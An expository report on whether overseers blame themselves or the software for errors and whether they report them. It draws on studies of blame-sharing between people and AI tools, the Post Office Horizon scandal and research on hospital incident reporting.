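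The insurance clerk's case falls between the loan story and the hacking story. If the clerk can see that the software misread £125.00 as £12,500, the hacking study suggests that the clerk will blame the software. If the clerk knows only that a wrong payment went out under their name, the case looks more like the loan story. Overseers who can't see the system's original output may be unable to tell who made the mistake, so access to it might affect whom they blame.

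A Boston Consulting Group experiment gave people a task closer to an overseer's. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals were asked to find the errors in a workplace document. Everyone received the same document, but the researchers attributed it to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". People who thought it came from an AI employee found fewer of the errors, felt less accountable and blamed the AI.

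Nyilasy and colleagues presented their AI as a member of the team too, yet their participants took more responsibility. Perceived autonomy might explain the difference, if a name and a job make an AI seem free to decide things while the phrase "Artificial Intelligence system" makes it sound like a tool. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect could reverse if people saw the AI as having broad authority. The division of labour also differed. In the loan story the partners made the decision together, while in the consulting group's task the participant only checked a document that someone else had produced. Many overseers likewise only check work, so the loan studies may overstate how much responsibility they would take.

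### Who else can take the blame

The loan slider let participants divide responsibility only between themselves and the AI, so they could not assign any to the manager who had paired them with the AI or the company that built it. Carro and Lagnado found that including the AI's developer in the story made people see the user as less of a cause but did not change how they saw the AI. Loan participants might also have taken less responsibility if they could have assigned some to the company.

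Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did the reverse by removing the AI as a possible target of blame. In their preregistered experiment, 199 people acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer (the company that provided it). Of the 190 people in this analysis, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

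One juror's answers show what could happen:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror first held the deployer most at fault. Once the AI was no longer an option, the juror blamed the user most and the deployer less than before.

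Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 of their first answers. When they divided the fault again without the AI, the victim or the user received more of it in 71 of those cases (73%) than if the deployer had taken over the AI's share. Much of this could be arithmetic, since the remaining three shares have to grow to add up to 100%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for proportional growth, the victim or the user still gained fault in 26 of 95 answers (27%), and the user gained in 16 of those 26.

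These jurors were judging strangers under legal rules, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about self-blame, but it does show that the options people are given can change how much fault they assign to the user. An overseer who thinks an AI was partly at fault but has to complete an incident form that lists only human causes faces a similar choice.

### Imagined failures and real ones

The loan participants never saw an application, so they had no memory of missing anything, and they had no job at risk. The studies by Dong and Bocian, Carro and Lagnado, and Nguyen and colleagues also used written stories. A real overseer may remember glancing at a payslip for two seconds, which could make self-blame more likely. They may also fear for their job, which could make them more willing to blame the software.

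When people do a real task, they seem fairly willing to blame the AI. The professionals who checked the document blamed the AI when they thought an AI employee had written it. Ren's students, who had accepted many of ChatGPT's wrong answers, explained their results in a self-serving way. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts. One had asked a chatbot how to jump-start a car and complained that it sounded confident even though it left out which way to connect the cables. However, when Banks asked for general thoughts about such systems, a larger share of the problems people raised concerned the technology's makers, its users or the circumstances, and a smaller share concerned the AI itself.

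People are much more willing to accept responsibility when surveys ask about it in general. Biswas, Omogbai Oluwaseun and Murray (2025) surveyed 630 users of generative AI for *My Fault, Not the Machine’s*, and 66.4% said they were primarily at fault for errors in AI-assisted work. *My Fault, Not AI’s Fault* (Du, Lins and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 466 participants, in which employees held mainly themselves accountable for both successes and failures with generative AI but also assigned some accountability to other parties.

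People may readily agree with "I'm responsible for what I submit" in a survey, where they have no error to answer for, but still find an excuse when a particular thing goes wrong. If so, the survey figure of 66.4% probably overstates how many people would blame themselves for a given failure. The chess study is a reason for caution about this argument, because its players did seem to lose confidence in themselves after real mistakes.

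### Accepting responsibility without feeling incompetent

A loan officer might think "I approve these loans, so I have to answer for them", or "I'm no good at judging loans". Either thought would justify moving the slider towards "You". The first is about the officer's role, and even an excellent officer could think it. The second is what Janoff-Bulman called characterological self-blame. The claim that overseers blame AI failures on their own incompetence is about the second thought. The loan sliders can't distinguish it from the first, because participants rated only who was responsible, not why the mistake had happened.

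Study 3 came closest to measuring feelings of incompetence. Nyilasy and colleagues designed it to rule out the explanation that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and that they take responsibility for mistakes to feel valuable again. They considered this explanation intuitive but unlikely. Participants rated how far they agreed that working with their partner "makes me feel devalued", "raises doubts about myself" and "makes me question my abilities".

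The results do not support self-doubt as the explanation for the effect. Participants with an AI partner differed from the other group by only 0.24 points in their agreement with these statements on the seven-point scale, which could be chance. Participants who doubted themselves more also tended to take less responsibility, by about two points on the slider for each additional point of self-doubt. In Study 1, similarly, participants who thought more highly of the team's abilities took more responsibility for its mistake.

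This is limited evidence against the idea that the loan results reflect feelings of incompetence. The statements were about working with the partner and did not mention the mistake. People who only imagine a failure may also have little reason to question their abilities, whereas the chess players had just lost points.

The distinction could matter a great deal for reporting. An officer who feels answerable for the loans may see telling the compliance department as part of the job, while one who feels incompetent or expects punishment, the subject of one of the sliders, has more reason to keep quiet.

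Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure willingness to report errors, and they recommend that employers create safe channels for reporting near misses that involve AI. In their story, the bank's auditors have already found the mistake by the time participants hear of it, so a proper test of reporting would need a different story in which only the participant has noticed the mistake.

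## The Post Office Horizon scandal: staff who were told the shortfalls were their own

Horizon, which British post offices have used since 1999, is accounting software, not AI. It is relevant because for many years the Post Office held subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches, liable for the system's faults. Subpostmasters work under contract to the Post Office, often from a counter in their own shop. They had to pay for real shortfalls that Horizon had often caused, whereas participants in the loan studies only had to say how responsible they were for an imagined mistake.

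Nobody measured self-blame among subpostmasters, so the case can't show whether system errors cause it or whether it stops people from reporting. Most of the evidence covers what subpostmasters did when the figures went wrong and what the Post Office told them. Many subpostmasters complained repeatedly, which fits poorly with the idea that self-blame silences people.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, estimated in its first volume that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted. Williams thought it almost impossible to count everyone who suffered, but about 10,000 people were eligible for redress in mid-2025. For some of them, the alleged losses were only tens or hundreds of pounds.

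The first volume retells witnesses' experiences as they described them. The Post Office did not challenge this evidence, and Williams made no findings about exactly what happened in each case. Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes were still some months from completion in July 2026. Firmer findings about Horizon come from the High Court, where about 550 people, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on their contracts in March 2019 and on the software that December.

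### How a software fault became a debt

Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and typed in the totals. Horizon compared them with the expected amounts, which it calculated from the opening balance and every transaction since. If the count was lower, the branch had a shortfall.

The size of a shortfall gave no clue to its cause. In an invented example, a branch starts with £5,000 in the till and a customer deposits £50:

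| What happens | Cash in the till | Cash according to Horizon | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | £5,050 | £5,050 | None |
| The clerk types £100 instead of £50 | £5,050 | £5,100 | £50 |
| Horizon records the deposit twice | £5,050 | £5,100 | £50 |
| Someone steals £50 | £5,000 | £5,050 | £50 |

Horizon created false shortfalls. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 faults, one of which affected branches between 2000 and 2010. Some had no effect on branch accounts, but even the Post Office's expert accepted strong evidence that about a dozen had caused lasting discrepancies.

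Mr Latif, a witness in the case, had trained other subpostmasters for the Post Office. He testified that he followed the usual steps to move £2,000 between two terminals and the money "disappeared" from Horizon. The Post Office answered that this could not have happened if he had followed the steps. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) believed Latif and compared the Post Office's general refusal to accept such evidence to maintaining that the earth is flat.

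The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. On its face, this does not cover a loss that never happened, but the Post Office claimed it could infer that Horizon's shortfalls were real and the subpostmaster's responsibility. According to *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), it maintained that a subpostmaster must have caused any shortfall by mistake or dishonesty, and that anyone who disagreed had to prove otherwise. The Post Office thus excluded Horizon as a possible cause, much as the AI was excluded when jurors had to divide fault a second time.

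Fraser's ruling reversed this. The *Initial Summary of the Common Issues Judgment* explains that the Post Office could recover a shortfall only after establishing that the loss was genuine and investigating its cause reasonably and fairly.

Until then, the accounting procedure pushed subpostmasters to pay. They had to put their own money in the till to cover a shortfall of less than £150. From 2005, they could ask for time to pay a larger one, or the Post Office could deduct it from their pay. The branch could not trade in the next period until the subpostmaster had completed a statement using Horizon's figures. Horizon had no button for disputing them, and a witness from Fujitsu, which supplied and ran the system, told the court that this was deliberate. Once the subpostmaster had paid, the accounts balanced, and Horizon held no record that anyone had objected.

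### What subpostmasters thought and whom they told

Maureen McKelvey had run her branch in Omagh, Northern Ireland, since 1990. She told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that her balancing problems began when Horizon arrived, that she had shortfalls most weeks and that she reported every one. Post Office employees told her nobody else was having problems, but she "didn't believe them for one minute". The Post Office suspended her in 2002 and accused her of stealing thousands of pounds. At her trial four years later, she proved she was away from the branch during one of the alleged thefts, and the jury acquitted her of all charges.

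Jacqueline McDonald took over a branch in Oxfordshire in December 2006. In October 2008, her line manager visited and told her that Horizon showed about £50,000 too much cash, which she knew nothing about. After an audit, the Post Office asked her to pay more than £93,000. By then she had called the helpdesk 256 times about transactions and balancing, an average of more than twice a week since she took over. She says she never received any meaningful help.

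McDonald at first denied all the charges. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and then also to theft because her barrister advised that this would minimise her sentence. The judge sent her to prison for 18 months, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Anyone who read only the court file from her original case would find a confession, although she had spent months telling the helpdesk that something was wrong.

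Martin Griffiths had used Horizon for years without trouble when shortfalls began to mount at his branch in Ellesmere Port in about 2009. Williams suggests this may have coincided with a new online version of the software. Griffiths asked the helpdesk for help over the next four years without success, and his family say it made him feel he was the only person with balancing problems. He became very depressed. When his sister told him that others had unexplained shortfalls and had formed a campaign group, he did not respond. His parents put all their savings, about £62,000, towards the repayments. Griffiths took his own life in 2013.

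His case comes closest to the self-blame account, because he seems to have become unable to consider any explanation beyond his own branch. But this is his family's description, and they did not tell the inquiry what he thought had caused the shortfalls. The debts could have made him depressed whether or not he blamed himself. Depression could then have made self-blame more likely, since Mezulis and colleagues found much less self-serving bias among people with depression.

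Deirdre Connolly, who ran a branch in Killeter, Northern Ireland, may have doubted both herself and Horizon. She called the helpdesk two or three times a week and worked through the manuals, perhaps because she suspected she was making a mistake. She also found Horizon difficult to use, and wondered whether the poor line she had to run it over at a rural site had caused the shortfall that ended her contract.

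### How being "the only one" changes the explanation

McKelvey and Griffiths's family described a common experience. According to Williams, a large number of postmasters who contacted the helpdesk complained that it made them feel they were the only ones with balancing problems. The helpdesk could also give that impression by not mentioning other cases. Geoffrey Pound, a subpostmaster in Devon, called two or three times a week and says it never told him of similar problems elsewhere.

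The psychologist Harold Kelley argued in 1967 that people explain an event partly by checking whether it also happens to others. They would readily suspect the software if every branch using it had unexplained shortfalls, but if only one branch had them, they would suspect whoever runs it.

Suppose a subpostmaster initially thinks that Horizon and their own mistakes are equally likely causes of a shortfall. They estimate a 5% chance that nobody else would have the problem if Horizon were faulty, and a 50% chance if they were making some unusual mistake. If the helpdesk tells them that nobody else has the problem and they believe it, their own mistake becomes ten times as likely as a Horizon fault, and the probability that Horizon is at fault falls from 50% to about 9%. Blaming themselves would then be a sensible conclusion from false information, and would not require low self-esteem or reluctance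 to criticise computers.

The effect depends on whether the subpostmaster trusts the helpdesk. A subpostmaster who thinks the helpdesk would say the same thing whether or not it was true learns nothing from hearing it, and should still consider both causes equally likely. McKelvey seems to have reasoned roughly this way. The statement was therefore most harmful to people who trusted the Post Office, who may have included many of its most loyal subpostmasters.

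Fujitsu's records contradicted the statement. In February 2006, a Fujitsu employee, Anne Chambers, wrote that one problem "affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser found that Fujitsu staff routinely mentioned known bugs in their internal records without telling the subpostmaster concerned, and sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office. In 2015, Post Office executive Angela van den Bogerd listed a failure to be open about problems, including "issues affecting few branches", among the lessons to learn. The helpdesk staff who told callers they were the only ones affected may still have believed it, since they might not have known what Fujitsu knew.

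Subpostmasters had little chance of finding out for themselves. Each saw only their own branch's part of the system, and its detailed logs were available for only 42 days, later 60. They could print the logs on till rolls, but experts for both sides agreed that people in branches could not identify the causes of some discrepancies without help from the Post Office. Subpostmasters did not form the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, the campaign group that Griffiths's sister told him about, until 2009, about ten years after the first branches began using Horizon.

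Unlike Norman's keyboard users, who seemed to be alone because nobody spoke up, many subpostmasters did complain. They still seemed to be alone because the organisation that received their complaints did not tell them about one another. If a software supplier likewise didn't tell the insurance clerk and the forty other desks about one another's reports, more reporting alone would not correct each clerk's impression that the mistake was theirs.

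### Why paying or pleading guilty need not mean self-blame

Fraser notes that some claimants paid shortfalls although they did not believe there was anything wrong with their accounting, so paying quietly did not always mean accepting the blame. Susan Hazzleton, who ran a branch near Chelmsford, says she reluctantly agreed to pay £4,300 on condition that the Post Office fully audited her system to find out what had happened.

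Connolly raised about £14,000 from her own and her husband's families after investigators accused her of stealing the money and giving it to paramilitaries. She said paying felt "like having money extorted from you with menace". She was also deeply ashamed that she had borrowed from relatives and that people in her town branded her a thief. Weiner associated shame with failing through lack of ability, but Connolly's shame seems to have come from what other people believed about her. Similarly, an overseer who seems ashamed after an AI error may be worried about being accused of causing it, even though they don't think they did.

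Fear of prosecution could silence people who had no doubts about their own competence. A subpostmaster who couldn't pay a shortfall could keep the branch open by declaring cash that was not in the till. This hid the shortfall but exposed them to a charge of false accounting, and reporting the original problem afterwards would have meant admitting the false declaration. Williams thinks many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting because lawyers told them that a theft conviction would probably mean immediate imprisonment. McKelvey says that after she was acquitted, Post Office employees intercepted her as she left court, walked her to her car and warned her not to speak to the press.

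The number of complaints doesn't show that self-blame was rare. Someone who put £80 in the till each month and thought "I must be bad at counting" would have had little reason to join a lawsuit or give evidence to an inquiry. About 555 people joined the group claim, while some 10,000 were eligible for redress by mid-2025. Those who didn't join may include many who blamed themselves in silence, but others may have stayed out of court because they were afraid or did not know about the case.

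### Reports that went nowhere

Fujitsu explained in *The BED Report* (2021) that it used its own monitoring to look for faults but also relied on incidents that subpostmasters reported, either directly or through the Post Office. It had logged thousands of incidents since Horizon began. Fraser found that the software did not alert subpostmasters to its own bugs, some of which went undiscovered for years, so it could not make up for a missing report.

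Yet even a detailed report could be recorded as the subpostmaster's mistake. Fraser found incidents that Fujitsu had attributed to user error even though visiting engineers or Post Office auditors had seen the problem happen and ruled that out. He concluded that statistics based on Fujitsu's labels for closed incidents were "wholly unreliable".

This kind of mislabelling could matter more than self-blame. In the first section's invented example, a rise in self-blame cut reports from 340 a year to 220. If the organisation recorded only one report in ten as a possible system fault, engineers would see 34 of the 340 reports, or 22 of the 220. Persuading overseers not to blame themselves would then give engineers 12 more reports a year, while recording every report properly would give them at least 198 more.

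Some complaints received no real investigation. Mrs Stubbs, who had 27 years' experience in her branch, reported shortfalls, and the Post Office promised her MP a full investigation. In a passage reproduced in *Post Office Group Litigation*, the judge said the investigation seemed to consist only of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". Pound says the helpdesk told him more than once that discrepancies would resolve themselves, and at other times told him to "make them good".

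Alan Bates, for whom the group claim was named, had worked with IT before and openly challenged Horizon's accuracy. He asked for more training, but the Post Office told him he was not entitled to any. It ended his contract while he was still challenging the system, and he believes that was why. His case is strong evidence that not everyone who used Horizon blamed themselves. Other subpostmasters could have learned from it that complaining was dangerous.

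The Post Office had evidence that some objections were justified. Since 2006 it had issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts each year, and subpostmasters could dispute them by calling the helpline. When they disputed corrections involving the bank Santander, the Post Office upheld 77% of the corrections, so nearly a quarter had been wrong. It did not keep comprehensive records of how other disputes ended.

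In July 2016, the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report on a blogger's claims about a Horizon error. A senior colleague ordered an urgent review but called it off the same day. The Post Office blacked out the reasons in the emails it gave the court. Its chair, Nigel Railton, has since acknowledged in *We apologise unreservedly* that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters".

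### The legal presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors, and anyone else relying on a computer record, to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in its branches.

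A defendant can challenge a computer record despite the presumption. If they produce some evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove that the system was reliable. But a subpostmaster on trial for theft had to know what to look for and could not get most of the evidence. For example, Horizon's record of the keys pressed in a branch existed only in audit data that the Post Office itself had to request from Fujitsu.

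Complaints from other branches would have been some of the best evidence of a fault in Horizon, but a defendant who believed that nobody else had complained had no reason to ask for them. Each conviction could then seem to confirm that branch staff were to blame, which made the next complaint easier to dismiss.

The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing it that ran until April. Restoring the old rule would be difficult, because prosecutors now use computer records in almost every case and might have to prove that the system behind each one worked. An alternative would be to require anyone who relies on a system's output to disclose its known faults, but that would have helped subpostmasters only if Fujitsu had stopped recording those faults as user error.

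## Hospital incident reporting: self-blame, fear and practical obstacles

Hospital staff often file no report of an incident, unlike the many subpostmasters who complained repeatedly about Horizon. Researchers have been asking staff why since the 1980s, and staff mention fear of punishment, lack of time and uncertainty about what to report far more often than guilt or shame. These answers help show whether self-blame keeps people silent, but they provide little evidence about whether AI errors cause self-blame, because they mostly concern mistakes by doctors and nurses, such as giving a patient the wrong dose.

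### How much harm goes unreported

A hospital's own reports can't show how many incidents its staff left out, so investigators from the US health department looked for harm in patients' medical records and checked whether staff had reported it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covers a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and physicians examined the suspicious cases and identified 302 instances of harm from medical care. Of the 293 that hospitals answered questions about, staff had reported only 40 (14%).

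Staff had reported two of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. They reported every fall, a common focus of hospital safety work, but only one of 17 events involving catheters.

Hospital administrators suggested why staff had not reported the rest:

| What happened, according to administrators | Share of all harm events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
| Staff usually report such events but did not this time | 25% |
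| Staff probably did not see the event as reportable | 62% |
| – No error was apparent | 12% |
| – It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| – It did little harm, or staff put the harm right | 11% |
| – It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| – Such events are frequent | 8% |
| – Another reason, or none given | 11% |

On this account, staff saw nothing to report in nearly three quarters of the unreported cases, so self-blame can explain fewer cases than the overall figure of 86% unreported might suggest. Harm does not always involve a mistake, and a nurse who regards a side effect as a normal risk of treatment has no error to feel guilty about. Still, self-blame could explain some of the cases where staff saw nothing to report. The employees in Norman's keyboard story also saw nothing to report, because they thought the wrong keystrokes were their own fault.

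Fear or self-blame could matter more in the 25% of cases that staff would normally have reported but didn't. The administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report. But they were guessing at other people's reasons about two years later, and a nurse who kept quiet out of shame would probably not have told the hospital's risk manager.

The HHS Office of Inspector General repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Its July 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had missed 49% of harm events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, which leaves about 35% that they had definitely captured.

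The later figure of 35% includes events that hospitals found through any surveillance system, most often by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Neither method requires anyone to admit an error, so the rise from 14% doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report.

The reasons for missing an event had changed little. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and found another 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. Hospitals identified only 8% of the missed events as ones they should have captured.

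### The obstacles that staff mention

Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, brought together 110 articles on why health workers do or do not report. The articles appeared between 1980 and 2014 and covered more than 29,000 people. The researchers counted 748 mentions of something that discouraged reporting:

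| Type of obstacle | Mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of adverse consequences | 161 | Lawsuits, blame, damage to a career |
| Reporting process | 110 | Long or complicated forms |
| Nature of the incident | 92 | Little harm, or a very common event |
| Individual characteristics | 89 | Thinking that reports change nothing, forgetting |
| Knowledge and skills | 84 | Not knowing what to report or how |
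| Work environment | 80 | Heavy workload, too few computers |
| Organisation | 76 | No feedback after a report |
| Team | 33 | Damage to working relationships |
| Professional ethics | 23 | Leaving the report to someone else |

Fear is the largest category of obstacle, but it accounts for only just over a fifth of mentions. Many of the other obstacles are mundane. For example, a nurse who can't find a free computer at the end of a shift may not file a report, even if they feel no fear or guilt.

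Self-blame is hard to find in these counts. Archer and colleagues give guilt as an example of the unpleasant emotions that belong under "fear of adverse consequences". But they divide the 161 mentions of that fear into types, and none is guilt, shame or self-blame. The types include a general fear of consequences (51), litigation (30), blame (24) and judgement (22). Elsewhere they count six mentions of emotional responses to the incident and nine of the way staff perceive themselves. Even if all 15 were about self-blame, they would make up only 2% of the obstacles. Emotional responses also appear five times as something that made people more likely to report.

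Self-blame could still be important despite its low count. Archer and colleagues acknowledge that some obstacles may appear often because researchers have studied them more. Of the 110 articles, 72 were questionnaire studies, in which people typically respond to statements that researchers have written. If a questionnaire includes "I am worried about litigation" but nothing about feeling ashamed, respondents cannot report shame by rating its statements.

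More recently, Smit and Peddle (2025) reported similar findings in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of 16 studies from 2019 to 2024 covering 3,782 nurses. The nurses feared discipline, demotion, financial penalties, legal action and losing their colleagues' respect. Many also did not know what counted as a reportable error, and some regarded near misses as a routine part of the job. This matters for AI oversight because an overseer who corrects an AI's error in time has also had a near miss.

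### Fear of other people's blame is different from self-blame

Fear of being blamed and self-blame can occur separately, and counting both as "blame" would make self-blame look like a much better-documented obstacle to reporting than it is. A nurse who gives a drug that the pharmacy mislabelled may be certain of having done nothing wrong and still expect the manager to blame them. Another nurse may feel entirely at fault for a wrong dose but trust the manager to be fair.

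Bany Hamdan, Javison and Alharbi (2023), in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, included both ideas in a survey of 211 cancer-care staff at a hospital in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia:

| Statement, paraphrased | Staff who agreed |
|---|---|
| I don't want to get into trouble | 60.7% |
| I'm worried about legal action | 59.2% |
| I'm worried about disciplinary action | 49.3% |
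| I may be blamed unfairly | 48.3% |
| Once those involved have learned from an incident, it needs no further discussion | 21.8% |
| Admitting an error would affect my self-esteem | 13.3% |
| I would feel like a failure if I admitted an error | 12.3% |

About five times as many people were worried about getting into trouble as expected to feel like a failure. The comparison is only approximate, because the statements about self-esteem and failure came from a different part of the questionnaire, with five possible answers instead of three, and people may not like to say they would feel like a failure. The statements were also about how admitting an error would feel, and people can blame themselves long before they admit one.

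Nearly half of the staff agreed with the item about unfair blame, and people who expect *unfair* blame presumably think that they were not at fault. Fewer (25%) thought that colleagues actually blame people who make errors. The paper's text gives this figure as 53%, but its table shows that 53 is the number of people who agreed.

About a fifth of the staff saw no need to discuss an incident further once the people involved had learned from it. The insurance clerk who resolves to read more carefully might reason the same way, without feeling that they are hiding anything.

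In another survey item, 29% of the staff agreed that healthcare practitioners should not make errors, while 44% disagreed. Norman described a similar belief, that skilled people do not make mistakes, as common to all professions. In this hospital, it seems to have been a minority view, at least among those who answered the survey.

Some evidence that fear reduces reporting goes beyond people's own explanations for not reporting. *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* compared staff at an Ethiopian hospital with high and low self-reported levels of incident reporting. Among the 291 people in the analysis, those who feared a legal penalty had about a third of the odds of reporting that others had, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.82). Fear of blame was not among the factors that predicted reporting after the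 researchers adjusted for the others. Perhaps blame mattered to these staff mainly when it could lead to a penalty.

Staff may also stay silent about failures that nobody would blame them for. Oweidat, Al-Mugheed and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, asked 308 Jordanian nurses how often they reported various incidents. Only 18.7% said they always reported equipment problems that harmed a patient, compared with 24.2% for staff drug errors that required treatment. If self-blame were the main obstacle, nurses should have been more willing to report equipment problems than drug errors. However, the nurses weren't told who had made the drug error, so some may have been thinking of a colleague's.

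When Bany Hamdan and colleagues asked what would improve reporting, the nurses most often chose clear guidelines on what to report, which 114 of the 139 supported. Anonymous reporting and individual feedback each had the support of 112. Attaching less blame to people who report errors came last of the 11 options, although 97 nurses supported it.

### Guilt, shame and the "second victim"

The patient is the first victim of a medical error. In *Medical errors during training*, Fatima, Soria and Esteban-Cruciani (2021) call the distress that doctors feel over their own errors the second victim phenomenon. They note that errors during training are associated with burnout and depression. A second victim may feel guilty, ashamed or frightened, and these feelings may affect reporting in different ways.

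In a classic 1991 survey, *Do house officers learn from their mistakes?* (reprinted in 2003), Wu, Folkman and colleagues contacted 254 house officers (doctors in training), and 114 anonymously described their most significant mistake. The patient had a serious adverse outcome in 90% of these cases and died in 31%. Even so, only 54% of the doctors had discussed the mistake with the senior physician in charge, and only 24% had told the patient or family.

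The house officers felt considerable distress. *How house officers cope with their mistakes* (1993), a second analysis of their answers, found that those who coped by accepting responsibility were more likely to make constructive changes in their practice. This is some of the best evidence that taking responsibility for an error can be useful. But like the clerk who reads each invoice twice, a doctor who changes only their own practice does not alert colleagues to the error. Also, only 45% of those surveyed replied, and the most ashamed doctors might have been the least willing to describe their mistake.

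Nurses have described similar private remedies in interviews. After an error, one paediatric emergency nurse quoted in *Paediatric Emergency Nurses' Perception of Medication Errors* became "obsessive" about clamps and checked them as many as three times before carrying on. Most of the Nigerian trainee surgeons in *Surgical residents as "second victims" following exposure to medical errors* also changed how they worked, most commonly by resolving to be more careful.

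In an interview in *Registered nurses' emotional responses to medication errors and perceived need for support*, a nurse described giving a drug from an ampoule that a colleague had taken from a cupboard and handed over. The nurse had assumed that the colleague had checked it. The nurse recognised that both of them had failed to check, but concluded "it was my mistake" because the nurse was the one who had given the drug. An overseer who approved an AI's wrong output could similarly take the blame and leave out the AI's part in the error.

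Other nurses in that study said that an error had made them doubt their professional competence. This is closer to characterological self-blame, whereas the nurse with the ampoule blamed an act. But the accounts don't fit a simple division in which guilty nurses speak up and ashamed nurses hide, because one nurse described feeling ashamed while telling the doctor what had happened.

Staff who blame themselves sometimes still file reports. *Negative emotions experienced by healthcare staff following medication administration errors* analysed the text of incident reports and found 14 in which staff expressed guilt and said they were at fault. In one, a staff member had given an intravenous antibiotic to the wrong patient, realised at once, spoke to a senior nurse and wrote that the error was "my fault completely". The reports can't show how often guilt prevents reporting, because staff who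 felt guilty and reported nothing left no text to analyse.

Some researchers think guilt could even help. *Attitudes of Internal Medicine Nurses, Surgical Nurses and Midwives towards Reporting*, a Polish study, suggests that guilt can be a positive motivation because people feel it when they have harmed someone or broken a norm. Themes from the interviews in *Nursing Errors in Iranian Nurses* included troubled consciences after an error and the duty to report errors so that others can learn from them. Neither study shows that nurses who felt guiltier reported more.

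The evidence connecting shame with silence is more direct, but it comes from very few people. A Swedish nurse interviewed for *Reporting adverse events* said, "First I didn't say anything because I was ashamed." The nurse later wondered whether others had been through the same thing, and was then ready to talk. The thought of not being the only one seems to have made the mistake less shameful, whereas being told they were "the only one" made subpostmasters see their own mistakes as a more likely cause.

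In *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*, Pramesona, Sukohar and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 nurses at an Indonesian hospital that had recorded no incidents in three years. One said that reporting an incident caused by their own omission would be embarrassing, "so I just kept quiet". This is among the clearest statements of self-blame followed by silence in the hospital research. But the same nurse also said they saw no urgency in reporting, did not know where to send a report and had no motivation because there were no rewards or punishments, so they might not have reported the incident even without the embarrassment.

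Another nurse at the hospital did not report an omission for fear of being transferred to another unit. This suggests that self-blame can silence people through fear as well as shame. Someone who believes they caused an incident has more reason to expect punishment than someone who believes a machine did. If self-blame usually works this way, hospitals could get more reports by reducing penalties, without changing how staff explain their errors. Aviation applies a similar idea by offering limited immunity to people who report their own mistakes.

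*No Blame No Gain?* argues that hospitals can hold people responsible for many errors without blaming them, and that doing so respects professionals' legitimate sense of responsibility. Its proposed "Responsibility Culture" faces the objection that people report less when they are held responsible. Wu and colleagues' results don't settle this, because they concern changes in practice rather than incident reporting.

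People also explain the same error in more than one way. For *Medical errors; causes, consequences, emotional response and resulting behavioral change*, researchers asked 130 doctors in training about the causes of errors. Among the causes the researchers classified as internal, the doctors most often cited fatigue from long hours (65%), while 63% cited an external cause, having other things to take care of. But a hospital that sets long shifts is partly responsible for the fatigue. A doctor who says "I was exhausted" may be accepting blame, criticising the rota or both, and only the criticism gives the hospital something to fix beyond that doctor.

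### Why a safer unit can record more errors

The number of recorded errors depends partly on how safe people feel, which also makes self-blame and reporting difficult to study. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relationships, but found higher detected error rates where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly.

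The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*. Edmondson then had another researcher observe the units and interview staff, without telling him or her what she had found. In the two units with the most recorded mistakes, nurses described mistakes as "natural and normal to document". In a punitive unit, a nurse quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate reflects both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

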